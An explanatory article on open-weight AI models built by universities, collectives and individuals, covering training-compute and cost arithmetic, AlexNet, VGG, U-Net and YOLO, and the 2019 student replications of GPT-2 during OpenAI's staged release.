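# Open-weight AI models built by academics and individuals

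## Open weights, training compute and what a model costs

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Large companies publish most of the well-known ones, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. University groups, volunteer collectives, non-profit institutes and individuals have also built open-weight models for text, images and games. Academic models once led the field. In 2012 a University of Toronto group used two gaming graphics cards to train AlexNet, the image classifier that turned many AI researchers towards neural networks.

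Companies have since moved ahead. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) lists 18 key open-weight releases between February 2023 and August 2026, all from companies. By contrast, Lambert's list of fully open models that mattered for research includes BLOOM, from a large community project, Pythia, from the collective EleutherAI, and the OLMo family, which Lambert helped build at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Much of the difference comes from how much computing power a model needs and who can get it.

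### Weights, stages of training and degrees of openness

A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of layers of small processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. Training adjusts the weights little by little to improve the network's outputs. Researchers also call weights parameters and measure a model's size by counting them, so a 1-billion-parameter model is essentially a file of a billion numbers. Anyone with that file and the necessary code can run the model on their own machine, study its insides and change it. Developers who release weights give up control of them because, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) stress in the *International AI Safety Report*, nobody can recall weights after their release.

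Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which the model learns from a large general dataset. A language model reads text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and learns to predict the next one. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller dataset, for example of model conversations or medical notes, at a far lower cost. Post-training is a broader term for the refinement that follows pretraining. During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at particular moments, so that they can resume after a crash. Publishing a series of checkpoints also lets other researchers study how an ability develops.

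Some developers release only the weights. Outsiders can then fine-tune and probe the model, but they cannot check whether a test question was in the training data or repeat the training with one thing changed. Doing either requires a fully open model, whose developer also publishes the training data and code. Some models fall in between, such as Nvidia's Nemotron models, which come with much of their training data but not all.

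Bengio and colleagues give their top grade of openness only to releases without restrictions on use, so they put BLOOM, whose licence restricts use, one step below it. Lambert counts BLOOM as fully open, based on what outsiders receive, which is what matters for research. A business would care more about the licence. For example, companies that sell access to Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, need a separate agreement once they pass a threshold of $20 million.

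### Who the outsiders are

Developers outside large companies include university groups, usually a professor and a few students; collectives, whose members meet online and mostly work unpaid; non-profit institutes, which have salaried staff and sometimes budgets much larger than a university department's; and individuals. Developers of all four kinds rarely own a large cluster of chips or make a living by selling their models.

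Academic and volunteer projects are not always clearly separate from companies. Academics sometimes train a model on a company's hardware, and the company may then want a say in the release, or its name on it. Some collectives have also led to start-ups, where former volunteers continue much the same work with investors' money. In such cases it helps to ask separately who designed the model, who paid for the chips and who decided to publish the weights, because the answers can differ.

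### Six operations per parameter per token

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication. For language models a short rule gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the number of operations needed to train one weight on one token, as *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* shows. When the model reads a token, it multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total, which takes two operations. To learn from the token, the training program then works backwards through the network. It uses two operations per weight to calculate how the model's error would change if the weight changed, and two more to pass the error back to the previous layer.

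Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used the rule in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* when measuring how models improve with size. They left out the work of relating each token to the earlier ones, which is small in large models. The rule is still in use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) applies it and puts the omitted part at about 2%. Its one change is to count only the active parameters in models that send each token through only some of their weights, as many recent models do.

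Most training runs on GPUs, a market Nvidia dominates, or on TPUs, which Google designs. The rule gives 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP for training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text. A single GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would take 300,000 seconds, or about 83 hours. At a rent of $3 an hour, that costs about $250. Training a model 100 times larger on 100 times as much text would cost 10,000 times as much.

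| | Small model | 100 times the parameters and tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 billion | 100 billion |
| Tokens | 20 billion | 2 trillion |
| Training compute | 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Time on one GPU | 83 hours | about 95 years |
| Rent at $3 an hour | $250 | $2.5 million |

The assumed speed is about 40% of the theoretical peak of Nvidia's H100, a GPU used in many of the larger recent runs. Real runs never reach the peak, because chips wait for data and for each other. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3.1, and *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering pretraining data, measured 56% in its own runs on 128 H100s. A newer chip helps less than its specification suggests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 18–21% for a GPU with more than twice the H100's peak, so its actual speed was also a little over 4 × 10¹⁴.

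Training takes longer with less optimized code. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data, trained 1-billion-parameter models on 32 billion tokens with default code, on chips of the H100's generation. Each model took 233 GPU-hours, compared with 133 under the assumptions above. The $250 estimate is therefore somewhat optimistic, but it is the right order of magnitude.

The price per hour also varies. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume $1.50 to $3.00 for a data-centre GPU. Consumer cards are slower but can be much cheaper. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a small lab's 2-billion-parameter model that took about 22,500 GPU-hours on gaming cards, at a local rate of about 31 cents an hour, and cost $6,891 in total.

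The example uses 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that a DeepMind study found to give the best performance for a fixed amount of compute. But in *Transformer Math 101* (2023), Quentin Anthony, Stella Biderman and Hailey Schoelkopf of EleutherAI advise against training any language model on fewer than 200 billion tokens, because the results are usually poor. By the same arithmetic, following that advice raises the cost of the small model to $2,500, which a student with a modest grant could still afford.

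### Why a large run needs chips with fast links

Ninety-five years on one GPU is impractical, and memory is also a constraint. To run a model, a GPU needs about 2 bytes of memory for each parameter, plus some overhead. To train it in the usual way, by EleutherAI's figures, it needs about 16: 2 for the weight, 2 for the current correction to it, and 12 for a more precise copy of the weight and the training program's records of past corrections. Training the 1-billion-parameter model therefore takes 16 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming card. Training the 100-billion-parameter model takes 1,600 gigabytes, enough to fill twenty 80-gigabyte H100s, plus space for the intermediate results of the calculation.

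Developers deal with this by dividing the work. They can give each GPU, or group of GPUs, a copy of the model and a different portion of the text. The copies must exchange and combine their corrections before the next step. If the model is too large for one GPU, developers also split its weights across several, which pass intermediate results to one another throughout the calculation. Either way, the GPUs spend part of their time communicating, and over slow links they spend most of their time waiting. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s, with links of 400 gigabits per second between them, some 400 times the speed of a fast home connection.

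A thousand gaming computers in a thousand homes are not equivalent to a cluster with the same total FLOP. They can do work that splits into independent pieces, such as playing practice games, but ordinary pretraining does not split that way. However, Bengio and colleagues report that newer methods of training across separate sites have made some projects less dependent on one large cluster.

Hardware in large clusters also fails. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) reports that one or two GPUs failed each week while BLOOM was training on 384 of them. Without recent checkpoints, each failure could have erased days of work.

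### The final run and the whole project

Developers usually quote the cost of the final run, which produced the released weights. A much fuller account exists for Olmo 3, a fully open family from the Allen Institute for AI. Its 32-billion-parameter model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in the main phase of pretraining, which by the rule takes about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the right-hand column of the table. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the time from the start of training to the evaluation of the reasoning version as about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, or $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

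That leaves out everything the team tried first. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, counted the GPU-hours for the whole family, which also includes a 7-billion-parameter model. The final runs took 1.49 million of the 8.34 million hours. The other 82% went on experiments, failed runs and the search for good settings. At the same $2 an hour, the final runs would cost about $3 million and the total nearly $17 million. The total excludes 4.9 million hours that the team used to generate artificial training text on different chips in Frontier, an American public supercomputer.

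The team ran the most trials where a single run took little compute. Trials made up 68.5% of the hours in pretraining. In the next stage, where the team tested many mixtures of selected data, they made up 97.5%, or 39 hours of trials for each hour of the final run.

Older projects had a smaller overhead. Cottier and colleagues estimated that total compute is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2, mainly from models of 2020 to 2022. BLOOM fits: its final run used 37% of the project's energy. Olmo 3, at 5.6 times, lies outside the range. Its own developers had measured less overhead before. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), which also has Morrison as first author, put the impact of development at about half that of training, for models with a simpler sequence of stages. (Morrison and colleagues now describe the same result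 as half of the total, which is a larger share, but on either reading the proportion has risen.)

Denain and Wu estimated that final runs also made up a minority of research computing expenditure at companies: 9.6% at OpenAI, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the smaller Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. These figures cover whole companies, including research that led to no product, so they are only roughly comparable with Olmo 3's.

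A small group may not have to pay for all those experiments if others publish what worked. Denain and Wu reason that developers behind the frontier, the most capable models of the day, should be able to skip much of the exploration. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle it. It still seems plausible that fully open releases help, since they contain the training recipe as well as the finished model.

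Cottier and colleagues estimate that research staff, including their equity, accounted for 29–49% of the development cost of four large models built by companies, and energy for only 2–6%. They left out the cost of acquiring data. Universities and collectives need labour too, but much of it never appears on a bill because students have stipends and volunteers have other jobs.

The cost also depends on whether a group rents or buys its hardware. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) prices a machine with four H100s at $130,000. The machine can train Pythia-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on far more text than the one in the example, in eight or nine days. Spread over five years of constant use, the purchase price comes to about $600 per run, but the group needs the full $130,000 upfront. This gap is far larger in dollars at the frontier, where the cost of the largest runs has more than doubled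 every year since 2016. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, while the training run cost about $40 million in hardware depreciation and energy.

Outsiders have obtained computing power in several ways. Some bought their own hardware, as AlexNet's builders did. Some received free cloud time, notably from Google's TPU Research Cloud (TRC, formerly the TensorFlow Research Cloud or TFRC), which lends TPUs to researchers. Others applied for hours on public supercomputers or worked on a sponsor's cluster. A few projects pooled volunteers' machines, and developers of small models can rent GPUs by the hour.

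## AlexNet: a university network trained on two gaming cards

AlexNet takes a photograph and ranks 1,000 possible labels, such as "leopard" or "mite", by how likely each is to be right. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, graduate students at the University of Toronto, built it with their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, and entered it in the 2012 ImageNet challenge, an annual contest in image recognition. They called their entry SuperVision; the name AlexNet came later. The contest's main measure was top-5 error, the share of test photographs whose correct label is not among a program's five best guesses. The Toronto entry won with a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

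Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) describe the network in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of their 2012 paper. The network has 60 million weights in eight layers. The first five layers are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the image, so the same few weights can detect a feature such as an edge wherever it appears. In the last three layers, which hold most of the weights, every unit connects to every unit in the layer before. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards, with about 90 passes through 1.2 million photographs.

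Those days of training produced one network, but the winning entry averaged the predictions of seven. Five had the design above and would have taken 25 to 30 days to train one after another on the same two cards. The other two had an extra layer and were trained first on the whole ImageNet collection of 15 million images. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%, which would still have won easily. Krizhevsky also spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network on a computer in a bedroom at his parents' house, according to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), an account from the Computer History Museum in California.

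### Splitting the network across two cards

Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the network the team wanted, so they put half of each convolutional layer's filters on each card. To save time, the cards exchanged results only at certain layers. Filters in the third layer took input from both cards, while those in the second, fourth and fifth took input only from their own card. The split network's top-5 error was 1.2 percentage points lower than that of a one-card network with about half as many filters, and it trained slightly faster.

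Other choices also helped the team train a large network on two gaming cards. They used units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. In a test, a smaller network with these units reached the same training error six times faster than one using units with a more traditional, curved response. Krizhevsky and colleagues say they could not have experimented with such large networks using the traditional units. They also trained on random crops and mirror images of the photographs, which made the photographs harder for the network to memorize.

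AlexNet's filters use the same weights at many positions in an image, so the rule of six operations per parameter per token does not apply. A direct count gives about 1.4 billion operations to classify one image and about three times that to train on it. The whole training run took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The 1-billion-parameter language model in the earlier example needs about 250 times as much. At the speed assumed there, an H100 would finish training AlexNet in about 20 minutes, at a rental cost of a dollar.

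### Why two cards were enough

The GTX 580 cost about $500 at launch, so the two cards cost about $1,000. Gamers had paid for most of the development of such chips. Graphics and neural networks both need many multiplications done in parallel, and in 2007 Nvidia had released CUDA, a system for programming its cards to do work other than graphics. Krizhevsky was unusually good at writing code that ran fast on these cards, and had already written code to train smaller image networks.

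The data came from other academics. Fei-Fei Li, now a professor at Stanford, began work on ImageNet in 2006. Li and graduate students collected pictures from the web, sorted them into categories from an existing database of English words, and paid online gig workers to label them. The team completed the dataset in 2009 and started the contest in 2010. For two years the best entries improved only slightly. Krizhevsky and colleagues later called the dataset "the essential missing ingredient" and gave much of the remaining credit to the researchers who had spent years developing convolutional networks.

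An earlier network supports their view of the data. In 2011 Dan Cireşan and others in Jürgen Schmidhuber's lab in Switzerland trained a convolutional network, DanNet, on GPUs and won four image recognition contests. According to Hsu, the datasets were smaller and the wins did not change the field. The method and the hardware were therefore available a year before AlexNet. The Toronto group built a larger network and trained it on far more pictures.

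Companies had more computing power than the Toronto group, but this had not yet given them a lead in recognizing objects. In 2012 Google trained a network with a billion connections on 1,000 machines, using ordinary processors and unlabelled images. *DeCAF* (Donahue, Jia and colleagues, 2013) cites this work as an example of efforts on larger datasets that had "only modest success". By 2013 three machines with GPUs could train a network of the same size. Companies were outspending the Toronto group, but the extra money was going into slower hardware and a less effective way of learning, and a better-funded rival could correct both mistakes.

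In their prologue, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that a leading conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. But they say computer vision researchers switched to deep networks within a year or two of the contest. By March 2025, according to Hsu, other works had cited the AlexNet paper more than 172,000 times.

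### Code in 2012, weights from Berkeley

AlexNet was not an open-weight model in 2012 by today's definition. Its builders published their fast GPU code, cuda-convnet, but apparently not the trained weights. *Caffe* (Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2014) includes a software comparison that lists cuda-convnet as open source with no pretrained models. The public code also seems to have been a general library without the exact contest program, since a group at Berkeley had to extend it to build the same network. Other researchers could still repeat the training, because they had the dataset, a detailed paper and access to similar cards.

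In 2013, Donahue and colleagues at Berkeley trained their own copy of AlexNet, following the published recipe with small differences in how they prepared the images. Its top-1 error (the share of images for which the network's first guess is wrong) was 42.9%, against 40.7% for a single original network. They released the weights with their software, DeCAF. Two more copies came with Caffe, Berkeley's next program for building and training networks. Evan Shelhamer trained one almost exactly as the paper described, and Jeff Donahue trained a slight variant, CaffeNet. Berkeley at first allowed only academic and non-commercial use of these weights, but its AI lab, BAIR, now offers them for unrestricted use.

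Many people who have used "AlexNet" have therefore used a re-creation. The version in PyTorch, a popular library for neural networks, follows the somewhat different design in a later paper by Krizhevsky. The original program belonged to Google, which had bought the three researchers' start-up, DNNresearch. In 2020, Hsu asked Krizhevsky about releasing it, and the museum then spent five years working with Google on the terms. The museum released thesource code on 20 March 2025. The Computer History Museum's *CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public* (2025) doesn't mention the trained weights.

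### Sharing weights through the Model Zoo

Berkeley's copy was useful for more than sorting images into the contest's 1,000 categories. Donahue and colleagues fed new images through the network and took the 4,096 numbers computed in one of its last layers instead of its final answer. They then trained a simple classifier on those numbers, leaving the network's own weights fixed. With only 30 training images per category, this method reached 86.9% accuracy on Caltech-101, a standard test of about 100 categories. The best earlier method, which combined five kinds of hand-designed image features, had reached 84.3%. A network of AlexNet's size trained from scratch on so few images would mostly have memorized them. Berkeley's copy could also process about 40 images a second on a machine with no GPU, so a lab could use the network without owning the hardware needed to train it.

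Caffe made this kind of borrowing routine. Yangqing Jia created it as a graduate student, and it was public by December 2013. Jia and colleagues complained that reproducing a published result could take months, and they released the training recipes and code along with the weights. Nvidia donated GPUs to the project. Within six months of Caffe's release, research groups at Berkeley and other universities were using it, and Berkeley researchers had used it or DeCAF in work with Facebook and Adobe.

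Caffe users soon had their own weights to share, so Berkeley set up the Model Zoo, which consisted of a standard format for describing a model and a wiki page where anyone could list one. Contributors chose their own licences and stored the files wherever they liked. ImageNet contains photographs from the internet that may be under copyright. BAIR believed it could freely release weights trained on them because the weights did not contain the original images, but said it could make no promises about permitted use if a copyright holder claimed the weights as a derivative work.

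### VGG and U-Net

In 2014 Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman, of the University of Oxford's Visual Geometry Group (VGG), tested how much adding layers improves a network. Their networks had up to 19 layers, compared with AlexNet's eight, and used very small filters throughout. Three layers of 3 × 3 filters cover the same area as one layer of 7 × 7 filters, with 45% fewer weights. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) reports that each network took two to three weeks to train on four Nvidia Titan Black cards. That is 56 to 84 GPU-days, compared with 10 to 12 for AlexNet on slower cards. Nvidia donated the GPUs, and a European research grant supported the work.

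VGG came first in the 2014 contest at locating objects and second at classifying them, with a classification error of 7.3%. Google's GoogLeNet won the classification task with 6.7%. Both entries averaged the predictions of seven networks, but the best single VGG network had a lower error than a single GoogLeNet, at 7.0% against 7.9%. A university with a four-card machine could thus still compete with a large company, although academia's share of notable models later fell sharply. The Oxford group released its two best networks, with 138 and 144 million weights. In 2015 Leon Gatys, Alexander Ecker and Matthias Bethge, at the University of Tübingen, used one of them to redraw photographs in the style of famous paintings.

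U-Net needed much less computing power. Olaf Ronneberger, Philipp Fischer and Thomas Brox, at the University of Freiburg, designed it to outline cells in microscope images, which means labelling every pixel. The network shrinks the image in steps to take in each pixel's surroundings, then enlarges the result. At each enlargement it brings back detail from the matching earlier step, so it can place boundaries precisely. *U-Net* (Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox, 2015) gives the training time as 10 hours on a single Nvidia Titan card with 6 gigabytes of memory. German public funds paid for the research.

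Labelled medical images are scarce because an expert has to mark each one. The Freiburg group had 30 for one task and made more by randomly bending and stretching them, much as real tissue deforms. U-Net won two categories of a 2015 cell-tracking contest by a wide margin. In the harder one, its outlines overlapped the correct ones by 77.5% on average, compared with 46% for the next best entry. The group put the code and the trained networks online, and researchers in fields well beyond medicine adopted the design. *Image Segmentation Using Deep Learning* (2020), a survey, mentions a version that finds roads, and the image generator Stable Diffusion has a U-Net at its core.

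### YOLO and Redmon's withdrawal

Joseph Redmon, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, worked on object detection, which means finding every object in a picture and drawing a box around it. A leading method of the time, built with Caffe, picked out about 2,000 regions of each image and ran a network on each one. *You Only Look Once* (2015), by Redmon and colleagues, introduced YOLO, a much faster network that predicts all the boxes and labels in a single pass. Redmon put code and trained weights on a personal website for anyone to download.

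The second version could process 67 images a second, more than enough for live video. Redmon and Farhadi (2016) report in *YOLO9000* that at that speed it scored 76.8 out of 100 on a standard detection test. They also trained a version jointly on a dataset with boxes around objects and on ImageNet, which had only labels. This version could name more than 9,000 kinds of object, though not reliably. It scored 16.0 on 156 categories for which it had never seen a box.

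Fast detection is useful for driver assistance and counting animals, but also for surveillance and weapons. In February 2020, Redmon wrote on Twitter about giving up computer vision research, despite enjoying it, because its military applications and threat to privacy had become impossible to ignore.

Two months after the decision, Alexey Bochkovskiy, who maintained a modified copy of Redmon's code, published YOLOv4 with two researchers in Taiwan. Other groups have since continued the series. *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) cites versions up to YOLOv10, the Chinese company Baidu's PP-YOLO, and a system based on YOLOv6 that detects hens piling on top of one another in cage-free barns.

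## Two student copies of GPT-2, 2019

Redmon gave up object detection years after YOLO's weights became public. OpenAI, a research lab in San Francisco, tried to prevent misuse of its language model GPT-2 before release. It announced the model in February 2019 but withheld the full version's weights. An undergraduate in Munich trained a copy and decided not to publish it. Two master's students at Brown University trained a better copy and put it online about eleven weeks before OpenAI released the original. Both projects used chips that Google lent them for free.

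### What OpenAI withheld

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, all linked from Reddit posts that other users had voted up. Given an opening, it could continue in coherent prose for a page or more, but even on familiar topics such as Brexit, only about half of its attempts were reasonable.

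OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses that worried the lab: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts, and spam. OpenAI published a paper, code for running the model and a small version with 124 million parameters. It withheld the full weights, the dataset and the training code, and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May, OpenAI revised its stance, as MIT Technology Review reported, and introduced the label "staged release". It would publish progressively larger versions, leaving time between them to see how people used each one. Four university research groups studied the larger versions early, under a contract that barred them from sharing the models.

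The plan could work only while nobody else published an equivalent model. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could build one, but expected few to be able to do so at first. The paper described the design, and the training text came from the public web, so the main obstacle was computing power. The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) estimated that eighty rented GPUs could do the job in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Someone willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight gaming cards and a machine to hold them for about $20,000. Many companies could afford this, but a student would need a sponsor.

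### Leahy's copy

Connor Leahy was studying computer science at the Technical University of Munich and had never trained a transformer, the type of network used in GPT-2. Leahy's *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) estimates that the project took around 200 hours of work, mostly in April and May, and cost Leahy €600–800 in cloud services. Training ran for about a week on a v3-512 TPU pod, a linked cluster with 512 processor cores. Google lent the pod for free but could interrupt the run at any time.

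Leahy got the pod almost by accident, according to *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share risky work. Google had first lent Leahy some older TPUs with too little memory for the full model. Leahy had more or less given up when Google's team emailed to ask for feedback on the hardware. Leahy sent detailed comments, mentioned GPT-2 and explained that it would need a full pod, and the team offered one. Leahy later valued the donated computing power at about $43,000.

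Training GPT-2 at the usual 16 bytes per parameter takes 24 gigabytes of memory, but even on the newer chips each core had only 16. Leahy therefore used a training method that stores less data about past corrections to the parameters. This was one of several departures from OpenAI's recipe, some forced and others based on guesses about details missing from the paper.

On 6 June Leahy announced the copy and said he planned to publish its weights on 1 July unless someone gave a convincing reason not to. In interviews with Shevlane, Leahy said he had a hacker's distrust of authority and had the impression that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. Copying GPT-2 had also been more attractive because the model seemed dangerous.

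Leahy had two conversations within days. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, explained how propagandists might use such a model, citing Russia's online campaign during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy came away more worried about misuse but still inclined to publish. He then spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies how to make superintelligent AI safe. The researcher did not expect the release of GPT-2 to do much harm, but argued that far more powerful systems might come later and their developers would need to be able to take their time over a release. The researcher saw OpenAI's delay as an early attempt to make that normal.

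This argument changed Leahy's mind at once. Leahy did not want to be remembered as the first person to break such a norm, and objected to a research culture that mocked anyone who hesitated to publish. On 13 June Leahy announced that the weights would stay private.

The copy also turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2. Leahy had assumed it was equivalent because the design and hardware matched, and had tested it on text that overlapped with its training data. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) gives corrected perplexity scores, obtained with OpenAI's help. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely words, so lower scores are better.

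| Test | Record before GPT-2 | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) | 39.1 | 18.7 | 43.8 |
| LAMBADA (last words of passages) | 99 | 8.6 | 109.5 |
| Penn Treebank (newspaper text) | 46.5 | 36.5 | 202.3 |

On all three tests, the copy fell short of the earlier records that GPT-2 had broken. Leahy thought it wrote less convincingly than even the smallest GPT-2, which was already public. Publishing the copy would not have given anyone the withheld model, but Leahy suspected that someone could save computing power by training it further. He kept it private partly for that reason.

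### Grover and the Brown copy

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, had meanwhile built Grover, a model of the same size and design. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, they studied what a propagandist could do with such a model and how to detect its output. They trained Grover on 120 gigabytes of news articles with their headlines, dates, authors and web domains, so a user could specify a headline and a newspaper and get a matching article. When Grover rewrote articles from propaganda sites, paid raters found the new versions more trustworthy, scoring them 2.42 on a three-point scale, compared with 2.19 for the originals.

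The largest Grover model trained for two weeks on 256 TPU cores. Rowan Zellers, Grover's lead developer, and his colleagues put the cost at $25,000, plus $10,000 to collect the data. The model processed about 420 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that takes 3.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, some 30 times the 1-billion-parameter example in the first section. Leahy used twice as many cores for about half as long, so a lack of computing power does not explain his copy's poor scores. Zellers told Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right but had used too little text and probably some wrong training settings.

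In late May the Grover team published its training code, smaller models and detectors. It gave the largest text generator only to researchers who asked by email, and vetted them with little more than a web search of their names. Zellers was not worried about a public release but did not want to offend colleagues who were.

At Brown, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen started from Grover's code. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) describes them as master's students with no experience of language modelling. They switched the code from structured news articles to plain text and left most of its settings alone. Leahy had to guess at settings because he had started in April, before Grover's were public.

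The students also had to rebuild OpenAI's dataset. They took links from an archive of Reddit posts, keeping those with more than three upvotes, and dropped files such as videos and PDFs. They removed Wikipedia because several standard tests use it. They then extracted the text from each page and kept only English. To remove near-duplicates, they compared the five-word sequences in each pair of similar documents and discarded those that overlapped too much. They also dropped documents of fewer than 128 tokens, which tended to be incoherent. They published the result as OpenWebText so that others copying GPT-2 would not have to repeat this work.

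On 22 August the students released the weights of their 1.5-billion-parameter model. They reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most tests. Shevlane judged from the scores that the copy was generally slightly worse than the full GPT-2 and better than the next largest version, which OpenAI had released two days earlier. It was the first public model roughly equal to the one OpenAI was withholding.

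Gokaslan and colleagues valued the computing power at about $50,000. An earlier version of their post gave $500,000 for the whole project, in which the students trained ten models and the first was the best. They removed the larger figure because it made copying look harder than it was. Gokaslan told Shevlane that a careful person could do it for under $10,000 by skipping the experiments and accepting a slower run of more than a month.

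### Google's free TPUs

Grover, Leahy's copy and the Brown copy were all trained on Google's cloud, as was CTRL, a slightly larger model that the software company Salesforce released in September. The student projects got their chips through the TPU Research Cloud, then called the TensorFlow Research Cloud, which was open to start-ups as well as researchers.

The programme's admission standards were loose, and Leahy had no funding and faced no formal test of qualifications. The Brown students had no success through the website, but someone at their university knew the head of the programme. The loan covered the TPUs but not all the related costs, so Leahy still had cloud bills to pay. In return, Google's team wanted feedback on the hardware and asked Leahy about papers or blog posts that might come out of the work. The programme continued to lend pods to individuals. *How I (almost) replicated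 OpenAI's GPT-2 (124M version)*, from 2020, describes using a borrowed 128-core pod to train a copy of the smallest GPT-2. The copy reached a perplexity of 21 on OpenWebText, compared with 17 for OpenAI's model, after about an eighth as many training steps.

Google had a commercial reason to be generous. Developers tailor the code for a large model to one kind of chip, so people who build on that code tend to rent the same kind. Gokaslan told Shevlane that for a time it was much easier to train a GPT-2-sized model on TPUs than on GPUs, and that published copies were good advertising. Nvidia responded in August 2019 with Megatron, an 8.3-billion-parameter model. Nvidia released the code, which helps sell GPUs, but not the weights, whose release would have brought bad publicity.

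Google's team wanted to avoid bad publicity too. It agreed to help the Brown students but, after the attention Leahy had received, asked them to release their model quietly. *OpenGPT-2* thanks the programme and adds that its gift of computing power did not mean it endorsed the students' views. Google had helped the students copy another company's model, but it was cautious with its own. In January 2020 its researchers announced a 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot and withheld the weights, citing safety and bias.

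The cost of a fast run was the main thing keeping students out, and Google removed it for these students. But Google's programme did not defeat the delay alone. The Brown students also had a friend at a start-up with unused cloud credits, and Howard estimated that a small company could afford to make a slow copy. Shevlane concludes that GPT-2 was large enough to make the students depend on a sponsor, but they could still copy it when sponsors were willing.

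### How long the delay lasted

| 2019 | Release or announcement |
|---|---|
| 14 February | OpenAI announces GPT-2 and releases the 124-million-parameter version |
| May | OpenAI releases 355 million; Grover's code and smaller models appear |
| 6 June | Leahy announces a copy, and a week later decides to withhold it |
| 20 August | OpenAI releases 774 million |
| 22 August | Gokaslan and Cohen release their 1.5-billion-parameter copy |
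| September | Salesforce releases CTRL, and the Grover team its largest model |
| 5 November | OpenAI releases the full GPT-2 |

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success that kept models like the full GPT-2 from malicious users for about four to seven months. Much of that delay was due to other developers' restraint. OpenAI reported on 20 August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet published a full-size model. The start-up Hugging Face and the Israeli company AI21 Labs held back their larger models out of respect for OpenAI's decision, although AI21 thought the fear of fake news was exaggerated.

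Companies found it easier than universities to withhold models, because they review papers before publication and employ policy and public relations staff. They can also overrule a researcher, which a university department rarely tries to do. But the policy needed everyone's cooperation, and the Brown students ended the delay by releasing their copy two days after OpenAI had described coordination as "difficult, but possible".

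The students had tried several times to reach OpenAI's researchers with technical questions but received no reply. Leahy contacted the company's policy staff, which the students never did, and got a call the next day. It is hard to know whether a similar call would have changed the students' minds, since their reasons for publishing differed from Leahy's.

### The case for release and the case for delay

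The students argued that many people could do what they had done, so withholding their copy would protect nobody. They also argued that defenders needed the model. Howard had similarly argued in February that withholding the weights would not stop the attacker he feared most, because a foreign government trying to swing an election could easily find $100,000. But it would stop most of the people who might study the model and build defences.

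The evidence for this argument came from a detector that Zellers and colleagues built from the largest Grover model. It distinguished Grover's own articles from human ones with 92% accuracy, compared with about 70% for the best detector based on another model. Part of that gap is due to size, since the other models had at most 355 million parameters. A Grover of that size scored 79.5%.

Even 92% accuracy would be too low for most practical purposes. Half of the test set was machine-written. If a website instead received 10,000 articles, of which 100 were machine-written, a detector that was wrong 8% of the time on both kinds would correctly flag 92 articles and wrongly flag 792. OpenAI thought a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. Detection also helps only if websites run the software and readers care about the result. Shevlane raised these points with Zellers, who accepted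 that detectors were not a complete answer but still thought that access for researchers mattered most.

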